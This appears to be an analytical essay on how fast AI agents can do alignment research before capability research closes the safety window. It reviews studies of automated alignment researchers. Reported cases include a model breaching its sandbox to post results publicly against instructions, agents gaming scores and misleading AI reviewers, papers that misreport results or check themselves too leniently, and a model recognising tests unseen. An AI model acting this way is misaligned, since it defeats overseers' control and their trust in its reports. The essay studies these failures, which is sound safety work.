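Tests also have a minimum length if the AI system being tested works for days at a time. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods. Staff using it saw unwanted behavior that the company's earlier evaluations had missed. In one case, they told the model to post its results only to Slack, the company's messaging service, but the public instructions for the task asked for a submission on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the restricted environment that should have blocked outside access, and then posted the results publicly. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox stopped them.

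A test doesn't always have to last for days to expose a persistent model, since an hour can be enough. But OpenAI found that its models got worse at remembering instructions during long runs. If a model starts forgetting a rule on its third day, a two-day test will miss the failure. Running a thousand copies makes rare failures easier to find, but each copy still has to run into its third day to show this one. Faster models reach the same point sooner, provided they spend their time writing and reasoning instead of waiting for programs to finish or people to reply. For the same reason, a laboratory can't compile a record of good behavior faster than its models work.

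OpenAI shortened its later testing by replaying earlier cases. It recreated a small set of internal tasks on which the model had misbehaved and reran them with new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low-severity. The model didn't necessarily repeat its earlier misbehavior in a replay, partly because of chance and partly because the recreated environments were imperfect.

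A laboratory could save more time by starting each replay shortly before the failure. But it can only replay failures it has already observed, and the next model may fail in a different way, so finding a new failure still requires a long run.

### Factories and agreements

Cotra's other slow steps, manufacturing and diplomacy, are outside research. A small pilot line can show that a design for protective equipment works, but it won't produce enough for a country. Robots might speed up production if they are good enough by then. But Cotra expects AI systems to be better at proposing a plan than at carrying out a year-long plan, whose success takes much longer to see.

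She therefore wants people to do this work early. In her interview with 80,000 Hours, she named stockpiles of protective equipment and vaccines as prime candidates, because they take a long time to build and AI systems may not be much help with them by the time those systems are dangerous. She didn't say how long the stockpiles would take.

Wiblin asked whether people should also plan meetings between American and Chinese diplomats in advance. Cotra answered that public understanding may take years to reach the point where politicians and officials would naturally consider a treaty that slows AI and devotes computing to safety. Unless they already know the idea, they may not think to ask AI systems to work out the details. Faster AI and smaller trials can do little to shorten that delay, so the main remedy is to prepare early.

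### How automation shortens the window

AI labor also speeds up the capability research that brings the window to an end. Let W be the number of months that the window would last if capability research continued at human pace. If AI makes capability research g_c times as fast, the window closes after W/g_c months. If AI makes safety research g_s times as fast, those months contain

W × g_s / g_c

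months of safety work, measured at human pace.

If AI makes capability research ten times as fast, a window that would last 24 months at human pace lasts 2.4 months. If safety research becomes three times as fast, the laboratory completes the equivalent of 7.2 months of human-pace safety work in that window, compared with 24 months without automation. If safety research becomes twenty times as fast, it completes the equivalent of 48 months. The table also shows how many three-week steps fit in the window one after another.

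| g_c | g_s | Length of window | Safety work at human pace | Three-week steps that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 24 months | 24 months | 34 |
| 10 | 3 | 2.4 months | 7.2 months | 3 |
| 10 | 6 | 2.4 months | 14.4 months | 3 |
| 10 | 20 | 2.4 months | 48 months | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | 4.8 months | 14.4 months | 6 |

Starting from the second row, a laboratory can double its safety work by either doubling g_s or halving g_c, but only halving g_c makes the window long enough for the six-step project described at the start of this section. A laboratory that relies on AI labor alone could do four years of safety work in ten weeks and still not finish a project that takes eighteen weeks. If its most important questions have to be answered in a long sequence, slowing capability research is worth more than one would estimate from the total amount of safety work.

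The formula assumes that both speed-ups begin when the window opens and stay constant, and that a fixed amount of capability research separates useful systems from uncontrollable ones. In practice, some progress comes from new chips, which arrive on a separate schedule. The formula also treats all months of safety work as interchangeable and usable, though limits on labor, computing power for experiments and capacity to check results can all hold g_s down. Finally, it describes a single developer, but if a competitor is ahead, the competitor's g_c determines when the window closes.

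The assumption of constant speed is probably the least realistic. The position paper *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026) models AI research ability as growing at a rate proportional to itself, because better AI researchers improve AI faster. This produces exponential growth unless slow experiments, scarce data or a shortage of chips prevent it. Suppose g_c is 5 for the first half of the capability research in the 24-month example and 20 for the second. The window then lasts three months, and the second half of the research takes only the last 18 days. AI systems would be most capable of helping with safety during those days.

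### The safety tax

This race can also be described in terms of the safety tax, which is how much a developer has to put into safety, relative to capabilities, to keep a technology safe. Most technologies don't affect people's ability to meet this tax. Better solar panels don't help anyone do safety research or negotiate a treaty, but AI might help with both. The tax rises if AI automates capability research first, because developers have to put a larger share of their effort into safety to keep up, and it falls if AI automates safety research first.

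Suppose a developer needs 24 months of safety work to build the next systems safely, but is on course to complete only 7.2 months' worth. If output rises in proportion to effort, it would have to multiply its safety effort by about 3.3. AI could make this extra effort easier to manage by helping companies and governments agree to share the burden, but that help has to arrive before the need for extra effort peaks.

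According to the safety tax argument, the tax peaks for systems somewhat more intelligent than people. Systems at about human level would struggle to gain enough independent power to cause a catastrophe. Much more intelligent systems could probably automate research in any field, so the balance between safety and capabilities research would depend largely on how people divided computing power between the two. Systems in between might be superhuman at some kinds of research and still poor at others.

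This unevenness may favor capability research over safety research, though the reverse is possible. Capability researchers usually have clearer measures of success, and some safety research takes philosophical judgement about which directions are safe. This argument is plausible, but it relies on guesses about the order in which AI will learn to do different kinds of work.

### A forecast of which research speeds up first

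A 2026 forecast, *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?*, tries to give that order a firmer basis. It concludes that most areas of capability research will become ten times as fast before most areas of safety research do. The author scored five areas of each kind from 1 to 10 on seven factors, with higher scores for work that AI could speed up more easily. For most scores, the author's own ratings count for five-eighths, and ratings from Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT count for the rest. The author's ratings are based on a sample of papers and on AI-written summaries of the daily work in each area.

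The table averages the scores across the five areas on each side.

| Factor | Weight | Safety | Capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear feedback on success | 2.5 | 3.4 | 7.5 |
| Progress limited by labor more than computing | 2.5 | 8.1 | 4.5 |
| Engineering more than insight | 1.5 | 4.9 | 7.1 |
| Short tasks | 1.0 | 5.5 | 5.6 |
| Commercial incentive | 0.5 | 4.0 | 9.1 |
| Low risk of sabotage by AI | 0.4 | 1.2 | 8.6 |
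| Available data | 0.2 | 3.3 | 6.8 |
| Weighted average | | 5.21 | 6.45 |

Agent scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and carry out tasks, scores highest at 7.35. Alignment theory scores lowest at 4.04, because progress is hard to verify and depends on insight. Pre-training, the first and largest stage of training a model, is the exception among the capability areas. It scores 5.37, below three of the five safety areas, because it needs so much computing power.

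The two most heavily weighted factors nearly cancel out. Capability research has much clearer feedback, but extra labor helps it less because it needs more computing. Doubling the weight on the computing factor would shrink the gap between the two averages from 1.24 points (5.21 versus 6.45) to about 0.14. The evidence on how much computing limits capability research is inconclusive, so the ranking is less secure than the 1.24-point gap suggests.

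The forecast in *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* took its author about a week, and the author calls its conclusions highly uncertain. It leaves out how well the work in each area can run in parallel, and the author acknowledges that a new generation of AI could speed up all ten areas almost at once. The scores rate how easily AI could help, so they can't be used as g_s and g_c in the formula.

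One of the author's proposals is for a company to use each new model on safety research for a month before using it to improve capabilities. If capability research ran at human pace for that first month in the earlier example with g_c = 10 and g_s = 3, the window would lengthen from 2.4 months to 3.3, enough for a fourth three-week step, and total safety work would rise from 7.2 months to 9.9.

Lermen agrees that capability research will speed up more, partly because a model can't fake high performance at a hard task but may be able to fake good behavior. Lermen cites tests of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in which probes of the model's internal activity found signs in 29% of transcripts that it recognised a test, though it mentioned this in only about 1%. A high score on a safety test is therefore weaker evidence of good behavior than a high score in mathematics is of mathematical ability.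 Alignment researchers also have to decide what they want from a system, for example when two people it is supposed to obey give it conflicting instructions.

### Safety research that resembles machine learning

Still, Cotra's observation that much safety research looks like ordinary machine learning gives some reason to expect a high g_s. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) supports her with experiments in which AI agents tried to reduce ten failures, such as deception and sycophancy, by giving small models further training. Each training run took about half an hour. For the seven failures where people had also proposed methods, the agents outperformed the best human method after an average of 6.4 hours, though the people had no chance to test and improve their ideas.

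Work like this has the short runs and clear scores that make capability research easy to automate. But Chen and colleagues deliberately chose failures that public benchmarks already measured. They distinguish these from hard-to-supervise tasks, where flawed human judgement could let an AI researcher's errors pass. Using a single value of g_s can hide the difference between the two kinds of research. A 2.4-month window allows 48 months' worth of research that AI speeds up twentyfold, but only 4.8 months' worth of research that it speeds up twofold. If people need both kinds before they can safely build the next system, their readiness depends on the slower kind.

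Automation may be similarly uneven in capability research. In March 2026, David Demitri Africa forecast that AI systems would handle tasks of about a week by mid-2027 if the length of task they can do keeps growing at a moderate pace. He thought researchers could then hand over open-ended machine learning experiments, but not a whole cycle of research. Carlsmith notes that difficulty in evaluating AI work can hinder automation in many fields. This could slow capability research too, and companies would have a strong commercial reason to solve the problem, though they might not solve it in time to help alignment research.

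Capability research also has slow steps. As models take on longer tasks, developers need longer tests to see whether a new model is better, unless they find a quicker measure that predicts the longer tests' results. If training each generation of models takes two months and testing it takes another month, six generations take 18 months, however fast the AI researchers think. If the dangerous system is six generations away, the window lasts at least that long.

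## Experiments on safety problems with a measurable score

Two Anthropic studies from 2026 give the most direct evidence so far of how quickly AI agents can do safety research. Both used tasks scored by a measure fixed in advance. Automated alignment researchers (AARs) proposed methods, trained models with them and checked the scores. They beat the human results within days, but the comparisons with people were uneven, and some of the AARs' methods stopped working outside their original setting.

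### Training a strong model on a weak model's labels

People may one day have to train AI systems that know more than they do. Their feedback will contain mistakes, and a system that imitates it closely will learn the mistakes too. Researchers study a small version of this problem, called weak-to-strong supervision, using a weak model in place of the people. The weak model labels a set of examples, a stronger model trains on those labels, and the researchers measure how much the stronger model outperforms the weak one.

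In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, described how nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 worked on this problem. The teacher was a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, and the student was a Qwen model with four billion. In the main task, the models had to judge which of two chat replies was better. The score was the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

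PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (best accuracy − teacher's accuracy)

The best accuracy is the student's accuracy when trained on correct labels. A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means it reaches the best accuracy. Suppose the teacher judges 60% of the pairs correctly and the student could reach 80% with correct labels. A student that reaches 64.6% then has a PGR of 0.23, and one that reaches 79.4% has a PGR of 0.97.

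Two of the study's authors spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and the best one scored 0.23. The agents then reached 0.97 in five days. These two scores are the study's main results. The agents' work took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000 in computing and model use, or roughly $22 per agent-hour.

Each agent had its own workspace and a different, deliberately vague starting direction. It could train models, send predictions to a server that returned a score, and share findings and code with the other eight. One of the simpler methods trained the student first on the examples the teacher was most confident about and then on everything, for a PGR of 0.68. A more elaborate method reached 0.93 by finding a pattern of activity inside the student that seemed to track the right answer and giving more weight to labels that agreed with it. Many of the directions that worked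 were ones the authors had expected to fail.

The comparison with people favors the agents in two ways. The two authors were tuning known methods, while the agents could invent new ones and started with working code for the old ones. The agents also worked far more hours in total. If the two authors worked eight hours a day, they spent 112 hours on the problem, about a seventh of the agents' 800, and nobody knows what people would have achieved with equal time.

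The agents could also submit predictions as often as they liked, so the test data guided their search. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that it effectively became a validation set, which researchers use to choose between methods. Some of the 0.97 may reflect choices that happened to suit those examples, so the results on fresh data are more informative.

### Fresh data and a production model

For that test, the researchers applied two of the agents' methods to two new tasks: judging whether answers to mathematics problems were correct, and whether code was correct. They could adjust the settings but not the methods. Anthropic reports that the best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, the latter still twice the human baseline. The second method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made performance on code worse. It relied on the student's own guesses before training, which were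 much poorer for code.

The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, using data on which chat replies people find helpful. The gain on held-out data was half a point, which is within the noise. The method uses the untrained model's preferences to correct the teacher's labels, and here those preferences were too weak to correct much. The researchers suspect that they elicited the preferences poorly, since they only had the model choose between A and B in a single token. Letting it reason first might have produced a stronger signal.

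Accounts differ on which method was used in the production trial. Anthropic's summary calls it the agents' most effective method, and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* calls it the winning one, but the full report by Wen and colleagues says it was a method that had scored 0.78 on the chat task. The method that scored 0.97, which transferred best to mathematics and code, has apparently never been tested in production.

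One failed trial of one method is weak evidence that such methods can't transfer to large models. Still, a safety team needs methods that work on the models it is about to release, and the method developed in the five days works on a model with four billion parameters. Any time that people or agents would need to adapt it would add to those five days.

### Ten alignment failures

The agents in the August 2026 study by Chen and colleagues ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and worked on a wider set of ten failures. These included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief), giving in to jailbreaks, inventing claims that a source does not support, and hiding uncertainty. The models being trained were open and had two to seven billion parameters.

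For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, or until their scores stopped improving. Each agent read a survey of earlier work and the results so far, chose a method, and wrote it up as a short paper without results. Each method then got half an hour of training on one H200 chip. A separate program tested the trained model, and the agent used the score to decide what to try next.

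Between three and five public benchmarks measured each failure. On each one, the authors calculated how much of the gap to a perfect score the training had closed:

share closed = (trained score − original score) / (1 − original score)

A model that goes from 0.6 to 0.8 has closed half the gap. The overall score is the geometric mean of the shares closed on each benchmark, which penalizes uneven progress. If a method closes 80%, 50% and 20% of the gap on three benchmarks, the ordinary average is 50% but the geometric mean is 43%. A method that makes no progress on one benchmark gets an overall score of zero.

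By this measure, according to Anthropic, the agents' best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap across the ten failures. For all ten, the top-ranked method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents never saw. The methods still worked on models between 1.8 and 4.7 times as large.

The trained models were also audited with Petri, an open-source tool in which one AI model invents situations meant to provoke bad behavior and another grades the conversation. The trained models behaved better than the originals on almost every kind of failure and at almost every conversation length. This is much stronger evidence than a high benchmark score alone, though every model in these tests was small by current standards.

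The improvement came with lower scores on other tasks. To qualify, a method could not significantly reduce the model's scores on general knowledge, arithmetic or following instructions. With the sample sizes used, however, the check would reject a method only if a score dropped by roughly 11 to 13 points or more. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them, and the arithmetic score fell by 10 points in the model trained against reward hacking. Each drop is within its own margin of error, but chance is unlikely to explain why instruction-following scores fell in all ten models.

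The study's paper also claims less than the earlier blog post. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner on Anthropic's blog, reports that the methods preserve general capability. The paper says they "largely" preserve it, and its title drops "reliably" and adds "well-characterized". The narrower title fits the evidence better, since all ten failures already had public benchmarks.

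### The comparison with human ideas

For a human baseline, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, covering seven of the ten failures. The researchers had worked in technical AI safety for 2.5 years on average, and each had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours per idea to specify a training method and its data. Chen and colleagues then implemented each idea, ran it with three random seeds and scored it on the same benchmarks.

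The agents took 6.4 hours on average to overtake the best human idea. That average includes three failures on which no human idea both scored above zero and preserved the model's general abilities, so the agents had very little to beat. On the other four failures, they took 8.6 hours on average.

The agents could try an idea, see that it had failed on one benchmark and fix it, but the researchers could not revise theirs. A fairer comparison would have given the 28 researchers the same two days of feedback, and Chen and colleagues say they don't treat their comparison as direct.

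The agents also benefited more from chance, because their result is the best of about 150 scored methods. If all 150 were equally good and chance moved each score by about three points (one standard deviation), the highest score would be about eight points too high on average. The human side had only about four ideas per failure, so chance would raise its best score much less.

Anthropic compares two different kinds of average when its summary says that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception while human researchers closed 20%. The 85% is an average of the best results from several searches, and the 20% is an average over all six human ideas. Anthropic also states that the agents' best method did 20% better than the best human proposal. If so, one person's untested idea closed between 60% and 70% of the gap.

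That idea was very similar to the agents' winning method. Both trained the model on its own answers so that it would give the same honest answer under pressure that it gave when asked plainly. The agents added pairs of prompts that differed only in whether a statement in them was true or false, so that the model would learn to correct false statements without also contradicting true ones. On deception, at least, the agents' advantage seems to have come mostly from the chance to refine an idea that an experienced researcher could also have had.

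The agents also refined existing methods on other problems. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, a technique from the published literature. On power seeking, 95% used preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers.

The agents were much cheaper than the researchers, at about $4 an hour in model use compared with $150 an hour in pay. If the 6.4 hours are elapsed time for a team of five agents, they overtook the best human idea after 32 agent-hours, at a cost of about $128 plus the chips. A single human idea could cost $1,200. Even if the agents' scores are several points too high, a laboratory could run many such searches for the price of one researcher.

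### An early version of Claude Opus 4.8

Most of these experiments used a strong agent to improve a weak model. During a safety window, developers would want the reverse, with the current model helping to align its successor. Chen and colleagues tested a mild version of this by asking Claude Sonnet 5 to improve an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8, saved partway through training. The checkpoint had received some initial training with alignment-relevant examples but not most of Anthropic's production alignment training.

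Sonnet 5 worked on all ten failures at once, because fixing one can make another worse. It could choose the training examples but not the training method. It tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best solution closed 65% of the safety gap as measured by Petri, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8. That solution used only about 2,400 training examples, drawn from simple templates and public datasets.

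Unlike the production trial in the April study, this search ran on the large model itself, so its results didn't depend on anything carrying over from a small model. It is therefore stronger evidence that agents can do useful work on the kind of model a company would release.

The seven-point difference from the released model is harder to interpret. Sonnet 5 spent 60 hours optimising its score on this audit, while Anthropic's production training had many other aims. Anthropic describes the solution as roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure, but that compares training for ten measured failures with training for everything the company wants from the model. Nobody tested whether the gains would persist after the further reinforcement learning on other tasks that a developer would normally do before release.

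Sonnet 5 was also only slightly weaker than the model it was improving (156 versus 158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index), so the run gives little evidence about cases where the successor is much more capable than the agents that train it.

### How often the agents cheated

Agents in both studies tried to raise their scores without solving the problem. Wen and colleagues do not report an overall rate of such attempts, but they describe agents that exploited accidental patterns in the data, kept the luckiest of many runs, or obtained the correct answers without learning from the teacher. The researchers had not predicted these tricks, and they disqualified the entries they caught. They ran the main search on chat data because the mathematics and code tasks offered too many shortcuts.

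In the August study, Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 proposed methods, or 2.4%. Twenty-six involved resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of getting a higher score by chance. Ten involved training data built to resemble the tests, and eight involved attempts to mislead the AI reviewer that approved each method (a few cases fell into more than one group). Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its failure, and none was among the methods they reported.

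The 2.4% figure covers only the cheating that an AI monitor found in the agents' transcripts, which included their reasoning. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its reasoning. A model that hid its intentions better could cheat more often and still produce a lower figure.

### Days and agent-hours

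Separate searches run in parallel are the clearest case of computing replacing calendar time, because no team has to wait for another team's result. If a laboratory gave one team of five agents all ten failures in turn, at 48 hours each, the work would take 20 days. Ten such teams could do it in two days. Both plans use up to 2,400 agent-hours, which cost about $9,600 in model use at $4 an hour.

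Within a single problem, it is less certain that adding agents saves calendar time. The nine agents in the April study worked a total of 800 hours, or about 89 each. One agent would have needed 33 days to work all 800. Wen and colleagues suggest that, in principle, thousands of agents in parallel could compress months of human research into hours. But a thousand agents would use up 800 agent-hours in 48 minutes, and a single training run in that study could take almost two hours, so most of the agents would have to stop before getting a result from their first experiment.

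The agents also seem to benefit from one another's earlier results, which take time to produce. When Chen and colleagues removed the shared forum and leaderboard from a search on sycophancy, the best score fell from 23.3% to 17.1%. This is only suggestive, because each condition had one run and repeated runs can differ by more than that gap. Neither study ran the experiment Trammell proposed, which is to vary the number of agents and see when adding more stops helping.

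More days also brought diminishing returns. Averaged over the ten failures, the agents reached about 80% of their final score after testing the first quarter of their methods. Two longer runs showed the same pattern. In each, twelve agents spent a week trying to reduce ten kinds of harmful behavior together in a larger open model. The score ran from 0 to 100 and was higher for methods that improved many behaviors at once. Each run had its own baseline, so scores in the table are best compared within each row.

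| Model | After 2 hours | After 1 day | After 3 days | After 7 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-32B | 11.2 | 17.1 | 18.3 | 21.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 4.2 | 20.2 | 38.7 | 38.7 |

On the larger model, the agents submitted another 112 trained versions in the last 80 hours, and none beat the best they already had. The agents could get higher scores, but mostly by making the model refuse harmless requests, and the authors rejected those versions. One rejected version of the 32-billion-parameter model scored 48.0, more than twice the winner's score. A fourth or fifth day of the same search was worth little once the agents had reached this trade-off.

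Some of the later gains may not have made the models any safer. Chen and colleagues audited methods from different places on the leaderboard for deception and for prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is reading. The untrained model scored 7.5 out of 10 for deception on Petri, where lower is safer. A method from the middle of the leaderboard reduced this to 5.4, and the winning method reduced it to 5.7. For prompt injection, the score fell from 8.7 to 2.5 with a mid-leaderboard method and to 2.1 with the winner. With only four methods tested per failure, they can't tell whether the benefit levels off or keeps growing slowly.

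The five days in the April study don't include the human time spent building the tasks and making them hard to cheat on. But Wen and colleagues report that understanding and verifying the agents' solutions took them far less time than coming up with the solutions themselves would have. They give no figures, but if the same were true of other research, fifty people could check the work of many agents.

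In both studies, the agents improved scores that stand in for good behavior. Neither study measured how much sooner people could build a safe successor. If nobody has noticed a new model's dangerous tendency, the agents have no score to improve. Chen and colleagues could test hundreds of methods because each took only half an hour to train. That approach wouldn't work for failures that take days to appear.

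### Later studies

Nobody seems to have independently repeated either study. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) has the closest set-up, because it reuses the weak-to-strong environment from the April study. But it examines how one agent's posted findings can sway another, and its agents receive stored scores. It therefore can't confirm or challenge the 0.97 result, which came from a single team of nine agents.

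Repeating long research runs would be useful because their results are erratic. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) found that agents on long AI research tasks sometimes produced competitive solutions but did not consistently reproduce their strongest work, and rarely produced real innovations. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) similarly found that agents made measurable progress mostly through better engineering rather than scientific reasoning. It gave them eight H200 chips and 12 hours for each of 25 machine learning tasks from the sciences. In the August study, too, the agents mostly improved techniques they had found in the literature.

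The most detailed outside evidence on alignment tasks comes from three case studies in *automated alignment runs are hard to study*, by a team at Arcadia Impact. In each run, four to six Claude agents worked on a problem, usually for about 16 hours, and submitted a couple of hundred results.

One group of agents had to teach a model sets of linked concepts, such as a color, an animal and a shape, so that it could fill in a missing one. Their score rose steadily, and the researcher in charge thought the run had gone well. But the logs showed that one agent had dropped its own work to copy a competitor, and another had submitted more than ten near-identical versions to exploit noise in the score.

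In the second case, the agents had to give a model a hidden behavior that would survive further training. The first methods reached the maximum score, so the agents devised harder tests and eventually found a method that worked. The team considers this by far the most successful of the three runs, and a second attempt went much the same way.

The third task was to collect evidence for a blog post, which AI judges scored. After about 150 submissions the post had hardly changed, because the agents had found that the judges scored inconsistently and kept resubmitting the same text. Resubmitting was also the most common form of cheating in the August study, but it was rare there, while every agent in this task ended up doing it. Agents running on a different model did the same when the team repeated the task. The team picked these three cases as illustrations, so the cases can't establish a general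 rate. They do suggest that the 2.4% rate in the August study depends heavily on its tasks and safeguards, and that a laboratory shouldn't assume the same rate for other research.

Human involvement may also matter more than the August study implies. In that study, giving the agents a human idea to start from did not improve their scores. But *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) reports that the best results in AI research still come from agents working with people. Its own experiments were on creating benchmarks, and people were especially important in coming up with ideas for the benchmarks. In both Anthropic studies, people had chosen or built the benchmarks before the agents started.

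## Research without a score, and errors that reviewers miss

Many research questions come without a benchmark. The researcher has to decide which experiment would answer the question, whether the answer is good enough, and when to give up on an idea. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on two such questions. Each was the central question of a machine learning paper that was not yet public, so the agents couldn't look up the answer. The paper's authors, who had already spent months on the same problem, graded the result as they would a conference submission.

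One question was about safety and came from researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. They wanted to know whether they could break a language model's personality down into separate traits and control each one by adjusting the model's weights (the numbers set during training). The other question, from the University of Toronto, was how to build an alarm that goes off when a model that makes predictions from tables of data becomes less accurate because the data have changed.

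### Good engineering, poor research

Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use, separate compute credits and full web access. The agents read the literature, repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People intervened only to fix a bug in the agent software, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a clearer rewrite. Nine of eleven collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors. The graders were impressed by the literature reviews and noticed that the agents' first hypotheses resembled the graders' own early ideas.

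The graders still rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. David Africa, who graded the personality paper, thought the agent had picked its traits by hand and trained on too little data. The agent also trained the model on text full of words typical of each trait, then measured the trait by counting those words. Viet Nguyen, who graded the alarm paper, said the agent made "a huge leap" when it tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no internal signal would.

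The agents gave up on their best ideas early. The one studying personality had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other rejected six approaches within fourteen hours and then never changed direction, though it had about 110 hours left. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. Each agent could send drafts to an AI reviewer, which never accepted one and raised many of the objections that the human graders later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that several more weeks would not have led to a positive result. If they are right, poor judgement limited these agents much more than calendar time did.

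Two rejections are too few to show how often agents fail. If agents succeeded on 30% of such questions, they would still fail both about half the time (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49). The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. The agents also had to submit a paper, so they couldn't simply report that they had found no answer. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of them are known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement is imminent, which could have affected the study's design.

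The team repeated the alarm task with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's agent software. That agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days and failed in much the same way, although it found real data where the Claude agent had relied mostly on synthetic changes. The failures therefore probably don't come from one model or piece of software. But they may be specific to the kind of question, since the team studied only two questions.

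### Fifteen problems from working scientists

In a larger study from October 2026, *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues asked ten scientists, most of them from US national laboratories, for unpublished follow-ups to their own papers. The scientists supplied 15 problems in fields such as plasma physics and quantum computing, and set the conditions a good follow-up had to meet. About half of the problems were exploratory, with no single number to improve. Nine AI agents each wrote a paper on every problem, and none of the 135 papers met all the conditions.

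Most papers were also untrustworthy. An integrity check found at least one violation in 114 of them. The paper and its code disagreed in 90 cases, reported numbers contradicted the records in 85, and the paper claimed work the agent had never done in 68.

The zero makes the papers look worse than they were, because a paper had to satisfy every item on a long list, and 128 of the 135 lacked some required file or record. If a paper needed only 90% of the items on scientific success, GPT-6 Astra would have passed on four of its 15 problems. The scientists set the criteria, but GPT-6 Astra graded the papers. It also received the highest scores, so it may have favored its own work.

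Claude Opus 5 failed the integrity check on all 15 papers, Claude Opus 5.5 passed on four, and GPT-6 Astra passed on 11. If other judges confirm this, newer agents are becoming much more honest about their results, though they still do not do what the scientists asked.

The results for Claude Opus 4.8 seem to conflict with the earlier case studies. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant misreporting in its final papers, while Lee and colleagues found that 12 of its 15 papers contained numbers that contradicted the evidence. Instructions may explain part of the difference. In the case studies, the lead agent was told to double-check its helpers' work, and it caught five invented or misstated results before they reached the final draft.

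Agents were poor at detecting their own omissions. Claude Fable 5 planned a set of experiments, left four of them out of the schedule, and then wrote a program to check that everything was complete. The program took its list from the schedule instead of the plan, so it reported that all 41 runs had finished. The researchers found similarly lenient self-checking in 58 of 64 sampled runs.

Lee and colleagues set no time limit, and longer runs did not produce better papers. Across one agent's 15 attempts, the hours it spent had no clear relation to the share of conditions it met. Harder problems may have taken longer, so this doesn't prove extra time is useless, but it gives a laboratory little reason to expect the same agents to do better if they ran for another week.

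When agents choose their own questions, originality seems to be a weakness too. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), two AI reviewers rated five papers produced this way fairly high for correctness and lower for novelty. Nobody had calibrated the AI reviewers against human reviewers.

### Tasks on which people's judgement is flawed

People noticed all of these failures. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) are more worried about errors that nobody notices. They argue that even without deliberate sabotage, an honest AI system trying to do good work could still convince people that a dangerous successor is safe.

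They imagine a series of AI agents, each of which works with people to do the alignment research for the next. The research ends in an overall safety assessment, a judgement of how likely the next agent is to be safe. If the assessment is favorable, the developer deploys the new agent, which then helps assess its successor. A mistaken assessment could therefore affect every later one.

Some research tasks are crisp, meaning that success is verifiable and experts agree about the answer. Proving a theorem and writing code for an experiment are examples. Fuzzy tasks lack clear criteria, though people can still be good at judging them. Almost anyone can tell whether a picture shows a bus, for example, but it is hard to write down the criteria. A hard-to-supervise task is a fuzzy task on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Asking more people doesn't fix this, because averaging removes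 random mistakes but not the ones everybody makes.

Many tasks in alignment research are hard to supervise because researchers can't safely put a powerful system in a position to do serious harm and see whether it does. They have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on small, deliberately misaligned models, and then judge how well the results apply to the real system. Even a task that seems well defined can require such judgments. For example, an agent that searches for bad behavior has to decide which behavior to look for and how to interpret an ambiguous transcript.

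When developers train agents on human approval, the training doesn't discourage the kinds of mistakes that reviewers consistently overlook, so these can enter individual results. Errors can also arise when people combine results that are each correct. Every result carries some uncertainty, and if many depend on the same assumption, they can all mislead in the same direction.

Science has usually recovered from bad judgement by continuing to test ideas. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether, until experiments and Einstein's theory of relativity led them to abandon the idea. Bowkis and colleagues think alignment can't count on this process, because an overly optimistic assessment could release a misaligned system before anyone discovers the mistake. Their argument is most convincing for the final decision to deploy,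 since earlier in the research people can safely find and correct many mistakes with weaker models.

### Why AI errors may be harder to spot

Human researchers make all these mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons to expect that reviewers will find them harder to catch in research done by AI.

Training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers can see and leaves the rest. Suppose an agent's work contains 100 errors, of which reviewers would catch 80. If training removes nine-tenths of those 80 and none of the others, 28 errors remain, and reviewers miss 20 of them. The share they miss has risen from 20% to 71%. The research has far fewer errors, but a clean review is now weaker evidence that it is right.

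AI systems may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For example, an agent might save a test for hidden disloyalty in a file called "scheming_test.py", from which the model under test would learn that it was being tested. More capable agents may rely on arguments that people can't follow. They also produce far more research, which pressures reviewers to hurry and makes it harder to see how the results depend on one another.

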